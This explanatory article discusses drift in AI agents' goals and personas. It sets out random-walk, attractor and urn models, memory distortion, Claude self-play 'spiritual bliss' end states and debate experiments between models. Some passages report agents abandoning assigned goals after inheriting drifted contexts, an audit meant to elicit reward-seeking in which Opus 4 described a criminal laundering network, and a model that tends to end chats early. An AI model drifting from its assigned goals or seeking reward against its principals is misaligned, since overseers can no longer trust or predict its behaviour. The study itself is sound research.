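# Directional and random drift in the goals of AI agents

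## What drift is and the patterns it can take

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. Someone gives it the goal at the start, but training has already given it a character, including a tone, some habits and requests that it turns down. Over a long conversation, a task of several hours, or months of work with stored notes, an agent can begin to act on priorities that nobody gave it or to present itself as a different character.

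Drift is a change over time in the goals, values or character an agent shows, beyond the variation between repeated runs of the same agent from the same start. A run is one history of an agent from a given start, such as one conversation, one task or an agent's whole life with a memory store. The software around a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so fifty fresh copies of one agent will give somewhat different answers to the same question. Those differences are not drift, because no time has passed between the copies.

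Drift in an agent's goals can be directional or random. Directional drift moves agents toward a particular end state, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and it may move every copy of a model the same way. A developer who knows where a model tends to end up can look for that end state before release. This isn't possible with random drift, which has no particular end state and only widens the range of goals an agent might have. The two are hard to tell apart because a single run that has drifted far looks much the same in both cases.

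### From language model to agent

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and on its context, the text it reads. The context includes the model's own earlier outputs, so what it wrote on turn 3 is part of what it reads on turn 4.

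Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model's context opens with instructions that state the goal and often assign a persona, the character the model is to present. The context also lists tools, such as a web search or a program that buys shares. When the model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again before its next step.

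Every model has a limit on how much it can read at once, and long tasks exceed it. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and continues in a new context that begins with the summary. Another is to let the agent write notes to files outside the context and read them later. Anthropic describes a Claude agent that kept tallies across thousands of steps of a Pokémon game and, after each context reset, read its notes and carried on.

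### Where change can accumulate

An agent can drift only if changes in it persist and accumulate. If it began every session with identical text and weights, its behavior could vary between sessions but could not drift, because nothing from one session would reach the next. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, divides the memory of language models into the weights, the context window and external storage, and change can build up in any of them.

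The context changes fastest. Models tend to continue a text as it has gone so far, so an odd turn early on can become a precedent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models held to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they started from a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted. The models themselves had not changed, so the drift must have come from the context. Starting a new conversation removes this kind of change, unless the agent has copied some of it into its notes.

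Notes outlast the conversation, but agents change them over time by extracting facts from old records, merging them and rewriting the result. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories through repeated rounds of this process and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or real. In one case, a woman's future plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate on a later task by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. This increase reflects how heavily the models relied on the notes they were given, but doesn't measure how often notes go wrong.

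*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which repeated summaries turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. The errors add up in one direction if each summary overstates the preference, but if the summariser understated it just as often, the memory would change without a consistent direction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other ways an agent can degrade while its weights stay fixed, including interference, where notes that help with recent tasks make older notes harder to retrieve.

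The weights are the slowest store to change and the hardest to inspect. Further training on an agent's own experience can alter them, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it is hard to find or delete a given fact in the weights and expensive to add one, so most deployed agents keep their memory outside them. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) orders the parts of an agent that can change by how easily people can inspect them. A file in which the agent describes its own character is easy to read, compare with earlier versions and restore. A reviewer can also read stored memories, but can't tell from them how strongly they will shape later decisions. Changes to the weights show up only in behaviour. Changes in one store also affect the others. An edited self-description affects what the agent notices, which affects what it saves and therefore what any later training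 can draw on.

### Reading goals from behaviour

There is no agreed method for finding a model's goal in its weights, and a model's reports about its own motives may not match what drives its choices. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) therefore infers goals from behavior, specifically from how a simulated fund manager invests. The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as a rational agent with goals and desires wherever doing so yields useful predictions, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it.

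A goal in this sense is a pattern in choices, and a drawback of this definition is that it doesn't distinguish between causes of drift. An agent that has lost track of its instructions may make the same choices as one that has taken up a new aim, and both would count as having drifted. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal has come to dominate the overall task, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needed. Such cases also count as drift in the wider sense if the change develops over time.

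### Three models of a changing score

Because goals are read from behaviour, a researcher can put a number on them. Suppose she gives an agent a score, x, on some trait after every session, with 0 as its starting point. Each session adds noise to x, a random change with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1. Three simple rules for what else changes x in a session lead to very different histories.

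In a random walk, each new score is the old score plus noise. Each session's noise is independent of the last, so the variances add, and after t sessions the variance across runs is t and the standard deviation is √t. Runs are typically 10 points from the start after 100 sessions and 20 points after 400, half of them above zero and half below, so the average over many runs stays at 0. A single agent at +12 after 100 sessions is therefore unsurprising, and its score doesn't need another explanation. *On trends and patterns in macroevolution* describes the same process for the traits of species, where it is called Brownian motion.

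If each session also adds a constant bias of 0.1, the average score after t sessions is 0.1t, while the noise still spreads runs by √t. At session 25 the bias has contributed 2.5 points, against a spread of 5. The two become equal only at session 100, at 10 points each, and by session 400 the bias has contributed 40 points against a spread of 20. A study that follows one agent for a few dozen sessions will almost certainly miss the bias.

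People who study fossils are familiar with the problem of telling directional drift from random drift. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, finds that the mean step of a random walk is often easy to estimate, except when it is small compared with the variance of the steps. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, write that a weak but persistent bias looks like noise on a fine timescale and like a trend on a coarse one.

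Using more runs can compensate for each run being short. Averaging over 40 runs of 10 sessions gives a displacement of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the same two-to-one ratio as a single run of 400 sessions. But 40 short runs cannot show whether the bias continues after session 10.

Directional drift may well stop. In the attractor model, the score is pulled towards some level, and the pull weakens as the score gets closer. If the attractor is at 30 and each session covers 5% of the remaining distance, an agent with score x moves to x + 0.05 × (30 − x) plus noise. The average step is 1.5 points from a starting score of 0, but only 0.1 from a score of 28. Half the distance is gone in about 14 sessions, because 0.95¹⁴ is just under one half. A run that starts at 60 comes down towards 30 at the same rate. The spread between runs also stops growing, because the pull shrinks old deviations while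 the noise adds new ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the spread levels off at a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2.

A restoring force is a pull toward a level that gets stronger with distance from it. Biologists call random drift with such a pull an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tests for a restoring force in dialogues by regressing the change at each turn on the value before it.

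| Average score ± spread across runs | Session 25 | Session 100 | Session 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 ± 5 | 0 ± 10 | 0 ± 20 |
| Constant bias of 0.1 | 2.5 ± 5 | 10 ± 10 | 40 ± 20 |
| Attractor at 30, pull of 5% | 21.7 ± 3.1 | 29.8 ± 3.2 | 30 ± 3.2 |

The models are easy to distinguish when their numbers are this far apart, but real cases will often be harder. Over its first five sessions, the attractor moves the average by 6.8 points in nearly a straight line, so an observer who stopped there would report a strong constant bias. A weak pull towards the agent's own starting point can also look like a random walk. If each session pulls the agent half a per cent of the way back, runs are spread by about 8 points after 100 sessions, compared with 10 for a random walk, and a dozen runs are too few to tell the two apart.

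Biology also gives reason not to conclude too quickly that drift is directional. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite work by the palaeontologist Gene Hunt, who compared directional change, an unbiased walk and stasis (variation around a fixed level) as explanations for 251 sequences of fossil traits. Directional change was the best-supported explanation for 5% of them, or 13% with more sensitive later methods. These shares are low even though the sequences probably over-represented lineages in which researchers already expected a trend. AI agents may not follow the same pattern.

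### Settling without a common pull

A run can level off even if no attractor drew it to that level, as two old examples from probability and genetics show.

Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one black. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. When the urn holds 10 balls, half of them red, adding a red ball raises the red share from 50% to about 54.5%. With 1,000 balls, it raises the share to only 50.05%. The steps shrink so quickly that the share eventually settles in every run. But the draws don't push it towards any particular value. When 70% of the balls are red, the chance of drawing red is also 70%, so the expected share after the next draw is still 70%.

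Chance determines the share at which a run settles. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) states the theorem that, starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The early draws have the most influence, and *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) illustrates this with repeated simulations in which the first handful of draws largely fix the outcome. If the first three balls drawn are red, red has a 15 in 16 chance of ending up in the majority. Economists call this effect lock-in, and *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* mentions its use to explain how industries cluster and how market shares arise.

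A small change in the rule stops the final share from depending on luck. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle points out that even with 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the red share always tends to one half. At a share of 70%, the balls added are on average 69.96% red, which is a tiny but persistent pull towards one half. Halving the distance to one half requires the number of draws to grow by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 500, so anyone watching the urn for a human lifetime would see lock-in. A run's eventual behaviour may differ from its behaviour over any period that somebody can observe, and for agents only the latter is available.

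A language model that reads its own earlier outputs is a little like an urn in which each drawn ball is put back with another of the same colour, though this is only an analogy. An opinion or turn of phrase that appears by chance in the first exchanges makes similar ones more likely later. Only experiments can show whether training also counteracts this effect, as adding a few balls of the other colour would.

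Neutral genetic drift also reaches a standstill, but by a different route. It is the change in how common a gene variant is when chance alone decides which parents leave more copies. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) compares it to repeatedly re-estimating a coin's bias. Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, gets six heads, replaces it with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and keeps repeating the process. The bias drifts in no particular direction, so its average across many runs stays the same. But in each run, a round eventually comes up all heads or all tails, and every later coin can only land that way. Because the average stays the same, a coin that starts at 60% heads ends at all heads in 60% of runs and at all tails in the other 40%.

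Crutchfield and Whalen extend the idea to chains of learners, each of whom learns only from a sample that the previous learner produced, as in the game of Telephone. An agent that has discarded the original record and rewrites its notes from the previous version is in a similar position.

Laboratory mice are a real example. Breeders keep a strain nearly uniform by inbreeding, but colonies in different places accumulate different mutations, and some of these spread by chance to the whole colony. According to *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats*, one widely used strain, C57BL/6, now has about 15 documented substrains. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* states that, in general, drift reduces variety within a population and increases the differences between populations. Someone studying a single colony would see it grow more uniform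 and might think it was approaching the strain's natural state.

### Two questions and four patterns

A plateau in one run could therefore come from an attractor, an urn that has locked in, or a walk that has hit a boundary. Watching that run for longer will not show which, but comparing it with other runs can. Reported cases of drift fall into four patterns, depending on the answers to two questions. The first is whether a run settles. The second is whether independent runs settle in the same place or, if they never settle, whether they move in the same direction.

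| Pattern | Does a run settle? | Do independent runs agree? | Simplest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk drift | No | No; they spread ever further around an unchanged average | Noise alone |
| Directional drift without an end state | No | On direction only; the average keeps moving | Noise plus a bias of 0.1 |
| Run-specific lock-in | Yes | No; chance early events decide where each one stops | Pólya's urn, neutral genetic drift |
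| Shared attractor | Yes | Yes, to within the noise | The attractor at 30 |

Directional drift is the broader term for any drift whose steps go in one direction on average. For example, a run that starts at 0 and moves toward an attractor at 30 is drifting directionally until it reaches 30.

Agreement has to allow for noise, so two runs at 27 and 33 agree if the spread around the attractor is 3.2. The runs also need to start differently, because an attractor is a state that runs approach from different starts. Fifty conversations that open with the same instructions and first message may finish alike simply because they hardly moved.

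A model may have more than one attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states from which runs end at that attractor. When a run starts near the boundary between two basins, a little early noise can determine which attractor it reaches. Repeated runs from that start would then divide between two end states, which looks like run-specific lock-in with only two outcomes. Runs of the same model from a start well inside one basin would all reach the same attractor, so results from one starting prompt may not hold for the model in general.

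### Return after a disturbance

Another test is to disturb a run that has settled and observe how it responds. The experimenter might add contrary text to the agent's context, remove some of its stored notes or restore its original instructions. The test also needs a control run that is identical except for the disturbance, because noise would make the two runs diverge even if neither were disturbed.

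The simple models respond very differently to a one-time push. In the attractor model, a run moved from 30 to 45 falls back to about 37 after 14 sessions and about 31 after 60. In the random walk, a run pushed by 15 points stays, on average, 15 points from where it would have been. A run with a constant bias also keeps the extra 15 points and continues to drift at its old rate. In Pólya's urn, adding 300 black balls when 700 of the 1,000 balls are red lowers the red share to about 54%, and on average it stays there.

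Under genetic drift, a run can return to its earlier state after a small push even though no force restores it. If the coin is stuck at all heads, with 100 flips to a round, and one flip is forced to tails, the chance that tails will ever take over is 1%, so the coin returns to all heads in 99 runs out of 100. If half the flips are forced to tails, it returns only half the time, so pushes of several sizes are more informative than one. A return from a small push shows that the run has settled somewhere stable, but other runs may have settled elsewhere.

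*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) applies this idea to language models whose output becomes their next input. It uses controlled insertions of text to estimate how robustly a run belongs to its basin, and it distinguishes a temporary switch from a lasting escape. It also warns that claims about basins are more fragile here than in systems whose rule of change researchers can write down. Researchers see the text and a score computed from it, and two agents with the same score may be in quite different states.

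Even clear evidence that a trait returns to a particular value doesn't identify the cause. Biologists often took a good fit to the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model as evidence that natural selection was holding a trait in place. *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models* calls this interpretation inaccurate and misleading, since several processes can produce the pattern the model describes. With agents, the measurement scale may produce it. If a scale stops at 10, a steadily rising trait will settle at 10 in every run and climb back there after any downward push. The speed of the return can distinguish this from a restoring force. Under a restoring force, a run that is twice as far away starts back twice as fast, whereas a trait rising steadily toward a ceiling moves the same amount each session from any distance.

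## Two copies of a model left to talk to each other

Drift can build up when a language model repeatedly rewrites its own text. Someone asks the model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on. After the first step, the model receives only its own last paraphrase and the same instruction, so any consistent change must come from the model and that instruction.

Wang and colleagues studied chains of repeated paraphrases in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025). According to the summary in Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the chains settled into stable two-step cycles, in which the model turns one wording into another and then back again. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the self-reinforcing nature of next-token prediction. Where a chain settles depends on the text it started from, because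 a paraphrase should keep the meaning of the original. A chain about the weather ought not to end at the same sentence as a chain about tax.

An end state depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a different prompt may remove it. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2026), Tacheny extended the work to prompts that ask for a negation. According to Ko and Geiping, the prompt's design strongly influenced whether a chain contracted towards a small set of texts or kept producing new ones.

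### What a chain of learners converges on

A theorem about human learning gives one reason to expect such loops to drift towards something built into the model. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains in which each learner works out a language from the previous learner's speech and then speaks to the next. Every learner has the same prior, which is the probability it assigns to each language before hearing anything. It updates those probabilities on what it hears, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that after enough learners, the chance of finding a given language in use equals its prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

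Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner's prior gives A a probability of 70%. Each learner hears one word. Speakers use a word typical of their own language 80% of the time and a word typical of the other language the rest of the time. A learner who hears an A word then gives A a probability of 90%, and one who hears a B word gives it 37%. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that the next learner uses A is 48%. That chance rises to 63% for the second learner and 68% for the third, and it approaches 70%. If the first speaker uses A, the chances for the first three learners are 80%, 73% and 71%.

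In this example, each chain keeps switching between A and B, and only the proportions settle. Crutchfield and Whalen's chains of coins all eventually got stuck, because their learners had no prior to pull a chain back after an unlucky draw.

A small change in how learners choose can make the preferred language certain to take over. With the prior for A raised to 85%, a learner who hears a B word still gives A a probability of 59%. Learners who always choose the more probable language will then choose A whatever they hear, so every chain stays at A permanently.

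In a language model, the weights act roughly like the prior. The analogy is loose, because a model in a conversation usually reads all the earlier messages, not just the last, and training doesn't make it an ideal Bayesian learner. Still, the theorem suggests that a loop with no outside input is likely to end in outputs that were already probable for the model.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

Self-play creates a loop of this kind by connecting two copies of one model, so that each copy's reply becomes the other's next message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports on tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes self-play between copies of Opus 4. Staff gave the copies very open instructions, such as "You have complete freedom".

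In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. The tone was warm and enthusiastic throughout. The copies thanked each other profusely, and the conversations then became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and they often included Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. The copies often drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but rarely mentioned supernatural beings. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

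Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, on average 96 times. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54, and each appeared in at least 99% of conversations. Emoji appeared in fewer conversations, with the folded hands in 42.5% and a spiral in 16.5%. The spiral averaged 15 uses per conversation, but this doesn't reflect a typical conversation, because a single one contained 2,725 spirals, about 91% of the total.

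When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before any spiritual talk, emoji exchanges or silence. These later phases appeared when the set-up kept the conversation going, which also makes it harder to claim that the copies were seeking the state.

The most surprising result came from Anthropic's automated audits, which gave Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, to see whether it would misbehave. Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Opus 4 began by describing a criminal network with hidden nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, then described the "profound beauty" of the system, and finished with single Japanese characters and a title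 of the Buddha.

A later audit makes the 13% look less dependable. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.1 reports that an auditor built on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations, each 24 to 64 turns long, with each of three models, including Opus 4 itself. A scorer looked for unprompted statements on spiritual themes, which Anthropic described as rare, with no clear change between models. The scenarios and scoring may explain the difference, since Anthropic warns that the choice of scenarios heavily influences absolute scores. If so, 13% isn't a general rate at which Opus 4 leaves a task to discuss spiritual themes. The later audit also wasn't a clean test of unrelated starting points, because when the target was Opus 4, the auditor was built on the same model.

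### Where later models ended up

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the self-play experiment across several generations of models. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each per model, varying the wording of the instruction to act freely in an open-ended context. It then classified each conversation's main topic and how it ended.

Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4, but in less than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The bliss ending, which Anthropic now described as long sequences of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, appeared in 32% of conversations for Opus 4.1. It disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward and was replaced by other endings.

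| Model | Most common topic | A common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange, 46% | Single-emoji exchanges, 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to conclude, 55% |

Copies of Sonnet 4.6 also ended up exchanging single emojis, in 66% of their conversations. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, wrote a sonnet together, and then tried to stop talking. One promised to let any further symbol be the last word and the other thanked it, but the next message was a picture of a turtle.

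The set-up was the same for all these models but the end states differed, so the end state of self-play must depend on something that varies between models, most likely their training. Some features recur, though. Anthropic noticed that copies sometimes began by inventing a small task to pursue together, but drifted away from it within a few turns. After that, they either signalled that the conversation should end or fell into repetitive loops.

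Copies of other developers' models end their conversations differently. In informal self-play experiments from February 2026, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to turn to engineering. Many pairs of OLMo models, a family with openly published weights, ended by repeating the same text word for word. These experiments used few conversations per model, so they are better evidence that endings vary than of how often each occurs.

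Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on open-ended self-play. Its automated audits do score "spiritual behavior", which covers unprompted prayer, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos. This score can detect a return of spiritual bliss during audits, but it would miss Mythos Preview's circular goodbyes because they need not contain anything spiritual.

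### Why the figures for Claude Opus 4 differ

In the 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that 90–100% of conversations between two copies turned to consciousness and related questions, but wrote only that "most" reached cosmic themes by turn 30. Writers often give the bliss state itself a frequency of 90% or more. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts it at about 100% of open-ended conversations, and Ko and Geiping write that the whole progression to symbolic communication occurs in upward of 90%.

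The Mythos Preview card gives a much lower figure, even for consciousness. It shows Opus 4's share only in a chart, from which *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary, estimates about 35%. Even as an approximation, that is far enough below 90% to need an explanation.

One explanation is that the two cards counted different things. A conversation counts towards the 90–100% if the copies discussed consciousness at all. The newer comparison gives each conversation one dominant topic, so a conversation with ten turns on consciousness can still be classified under another topic. The word counts fit this explanation, because a word can appear in all 200 conversations without being the main subject of any. The opening instructions also differed, and Tacheny's work on rewriting chains shows that wording can change where a loop goes.

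The counts of endings have a similar problem, because Anthropic changed its categories. In 2025, it treated emoji exchanges and silence as part of the spiritual bliss state, but in 2026 it separated celebratory, cosmic-themed endings from those that collapsed into single emoji or blank messages. The same transcript might therefore count as bliss in 2025 but not in 2026. The fall from "most" conversations for Opus 4 to 32% for Opus 4.1 may be due more to the new definition than to any change in the model. The evidence that bliss endings disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward is more convincing, because Anthropic applied one set of categories to all the models in that comparison.

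### Debates between copies and between rivals

Open-ended prompts leave a model free to talk about itself, so it is unsurprising that consciousness comes up. Ko and Geiping instead chose 20 controversial subjects for their models to discuss, including the death penalty, zoos and school uniforms, and ran conversations of 20 turns. They gave one participant an argument for the proposition and the other an argument against it. The participants were copies of one model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

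To compare the conversations, Ko and Geiping used a separate program to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar texts. They subtracted the average embedding for each subject, so that replies about zoos and taxes would not count as different merely because of their subjects. Each conversation then became a path through a 384-dimensional space. The paths of different models began close together and separated over the turns.

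The main evidence for distinct end regions is a basin separation score. To score a model, Ko and Geiping calculated the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divided this by the average squared distance of the model's own final replies from their centre. They interpreted scores above 1 as meaning that the model's basin was separate from its neighbour's. Scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Claude Opus had only 10 turns because of cost.

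The threshold of 1 does not support that conclusion. Write W for a model's spread and D for the distance between the two models' centres. The score then works out as

S = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A).

The added terms are never negative, so S is always at least 1. Two models with identical spreads and identical centres would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which was possible because their nearest neighbour, Gemini Flash, had an unusually small spread. Going by the published spreads, the distance between the two centres for Nemotron was about 0.55 times the distance from a typical Nemotron reply to Nemotron's own centre.

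Groups with nearby centres can still be distinct in 384 dimensions, so this doesn't show that the models ended up alike. Ko and Geiping also measured how well final replies grouped by model, using a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.066 for grouping by model and −0.032 for grouping by subject. When they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, they almost never got a score as strong as the one for models. So the models did differ, but the grouping was weak, and this test used a two-dimensional projection of the data.

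Two controls make it less likely that the debate format or luck explains the differences. Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with a neutral "discussant" role, and the paths still separated by model. They also repeated some debates with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and the repeats reached comparable regions.

When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies each model gave when it discussed the same subject with a copy of itself. This average covers 17 pairs. The distance shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

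Paired models often pulled on each other unequally. Ko and Geiping placed each model on a line where 0 is its own self-play endpoint and 1 is its partner's. Claude Haiku moved 0.27 of the way on average, whereas GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Nano had only one partner, so its figure may be due to that partner. Haiku had five partners and moved four of them clearly more than they moved it. With the fifth, Qwen 3.5, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

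Models also moved away from the line between the two endpoints, on average by about 0.8 of the distance between the endpoints. Part of this movement reflects ordinary variation from subject to subject, but it means that two self-play endpoints aren't enough to predict where a mixed conversation will end.

Another language model scored the replies for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku had by far the highest score for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Models talking to Haiku also did this more than when they talked to copies of themselves. Most of the changes were in style, so they are evidence of drift in character more than in goals.

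The models also rated their agreement with statements on each subject from 1 to 5. When copies of the same model talked without assigned roles, their ratings levelled off at a point that depended on the model. Grok stayed on the supportive side and Haiku just below the midpoint, and neither became steadily more extreme. When the models had opposing roles and different partners, some softened towards neutral, some changed sides and some barely moved. Convergence in style is therefore not enough to predict whether two models will agree.

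### Do these end states qualify as attractors?

Clusters at turn 20 don't by themselves show that runs from different starts approach the same state, or that they return to it after a disturbance. If two models' scores followed the constant-bias rule from the previous section, with biases of 0.1 and −0.1, their runs would form clear clusters around 40 and −40 after 400 sessions, each with a spread of 20. These clusters would show that the models differ, but they would still be moving apart, and neither model would have an attractor.

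One sign of an attractor would be that conversations on different subjects grow more alike. In Ko and Geiping's data, the spread across subjects fell by 13% to 40% between the first and last turns for three models and rose for the other five. An increase doesn't rule out an attractor, because conversations that start close together can spread out until noise and the pull towards the attractor balance. Showing that the spread has stopped growing would take conversations well beyond turn 20.

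Combining the two bodies of work gives better evidence. In Anthropic's open-ended self-play, the conversation itself was the main topic for Claude Haiku 4.5, in 50% of conversations. Ko and Geiping tested the same model on school uniforms and the death penalty, and it again stood out for commenting on the conversation. The model therefore showed the same tendency from very different starting points. The audits in which Opus 4 went from crime to Buddhism suggest the same kind of persistence, though that happened in a minority of cases.

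About two-thirds of Opus 4.1's conversations did not end in bliss, so the model may have had more than one basin. Ko and Geiping cite Bricknell, who found distinct clusters of end states in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict them from the input conversations. Anthropic's totals for Opus 4.1 don't show whether a conversation's ending depended on its opening or on chance in the early turns.

Neither Anthropic's self-play comparison nor Ko and Geiping's role and seed controls disturb a conversation that has already settled. Mixed play comes close, since the partner pushes a model away from its usual endpoint, but the push continues until the last turn. An experimenter could replace the partner with a copy of the model after turn 20 and see whether the conversation moves back towards the self-play region. For the bliss state, the experimenter could insert a question about plumbing at turn 30 and compare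 the next 30 turns with an undisturbed control. A return to cosmic unity after the question is answered would be strong evidence of an attractor, while further talk about plumbing would suggest that the earlier state persisted only because nothing interrupted it.

### Why a small tendency might take over

Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2025) compares conversations between two copies of Claude to repeated image generation. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image and then fed each result back in, hundreds of rounds could end in grotesque caricatures of Black people, whatever the original showed. Alexander suggests that the model had a bias towards adding diversity that was too slight to notice in one image but accumulated over many rounds. He suggests that Claude has a similarly slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss.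 He calls this just a theory.

Spiritual content can build up over a conversation if each reply keeps most of what was in the previous message and adds a little more. Suppose a message's spiritual content is scored from 0 to 1, and each reply keeps 90% of the previous message's score and adds 0.05. Starting from 0, the score is 0.05 after one reply, 0.26 after seven and 0.48 after 30. It levels off at 0.5, where each reply loses 0.05 and adds 0.05. A conversation that started at 1 would fall to the same level.

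This is the attractor model from the previous section, with a pull of 10% towards 0.5. A constant bias produces an attractor here because part of the earlier content fades at each step. The score settles at the bias divided by the fraction that fades, which is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. If replies keep 95% of the previous score, that level doubles to 1, the top of the scale. A human user who keeps turning the conversation to other matters lowers it. If only 45% of the score survives from one reply to the next, it settles at 0.09, which a reader might well miss. That fits Alexander's observation that Claude will answer a question about flatworm genetics without any detectable mysticism.

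Ko and Geiping describe a slightly different version, in which each copy returns an intensified form of its partner's positive tendencies. Suppose each reply raises the score by 10%. A conversation that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.17 after 30 replies, but it reaches the top of the scale after about 49. One that starts at exactly 0 stays there. The rise speeds up over time, whereas with a constant bias it slows down. Researchers could tell the two apart by scoring transcripts turn by turn, but not from totals for whole conversations.

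Either version is weak because it would work for almost any bias. If the bias is too small to see in a single reply, it is easy to infer one afterwards from wherever the conversation ended. Mythos Preview provides a better test because users noticed a tendency in normal conversations. Anthropic's staff found that the model often tried to end a chat earlier than the user expected. In self-play, where it couldn't leave, 55% of conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to conclude.

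Amplification also doesn't explain why Claude's bias would be spiritual. Alexander argues that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious made its default persona "kind of a hippie", and that such a character would also be interested in meditation. This would explain how the theme could appear without anyone training for it. But Anthropic's staff also describe Mythos Preview as warm and empathetic, and conversations between its copies don't end in bliss. Those traits can't be enough on their own, and Alexander doesn't identify what else in Opus 4 contributed.

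Politeness could explain some of what happens late in a conversation. Assistants learn to acknowledge what the other party wrote, thank them and build on it. When both parties do this, compliments can lead to more compliments, and neither has a reason to change the subject. If they also can't end the conversation, they keep saying goodbye. The exit experiment supports this explanation, because copies of Opus 4 that could leave did so after expressing gratitude but before the silence and the emoji. Single-emoji exchanges between copies of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 look like the same problem, though they lack the mystical content.

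However, politeness doesn't explain the Sanskrit, and models can develop a settled style of conversation without being polite. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok 4.1 had the lowest agreement score, 0.12, and a high negativity score. Its copies kept arguing but still had a recognisable style of their own by the end.

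## Assigned characters and the default assistant persona

Researchers have reported two kinds of persona drift that seem to contradict each other. Models told to play a character drift towards the default assistant, the polite and helpful persona that training gave them. But in some conversations, a model with no assigned character drifts away from that default. If the default were an attractor, that would explain the first drift, but it should also prevent the second.

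### Sarcastic and cold characters over 100 turns

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested two characters on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sarcastic character had to mock the user while still giving sound advice. The cold character had to answer formally and without empathy, like a machine. In a third condition, the models had no character instructions.

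A language model wrote the user's side of 100 conversations in advance. Each had 100 messages about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. Every model received the same messages in every condition, so the simulated user could not react to the replies. Another model then scored all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathic language and anthropomorphism (how human the model seems).

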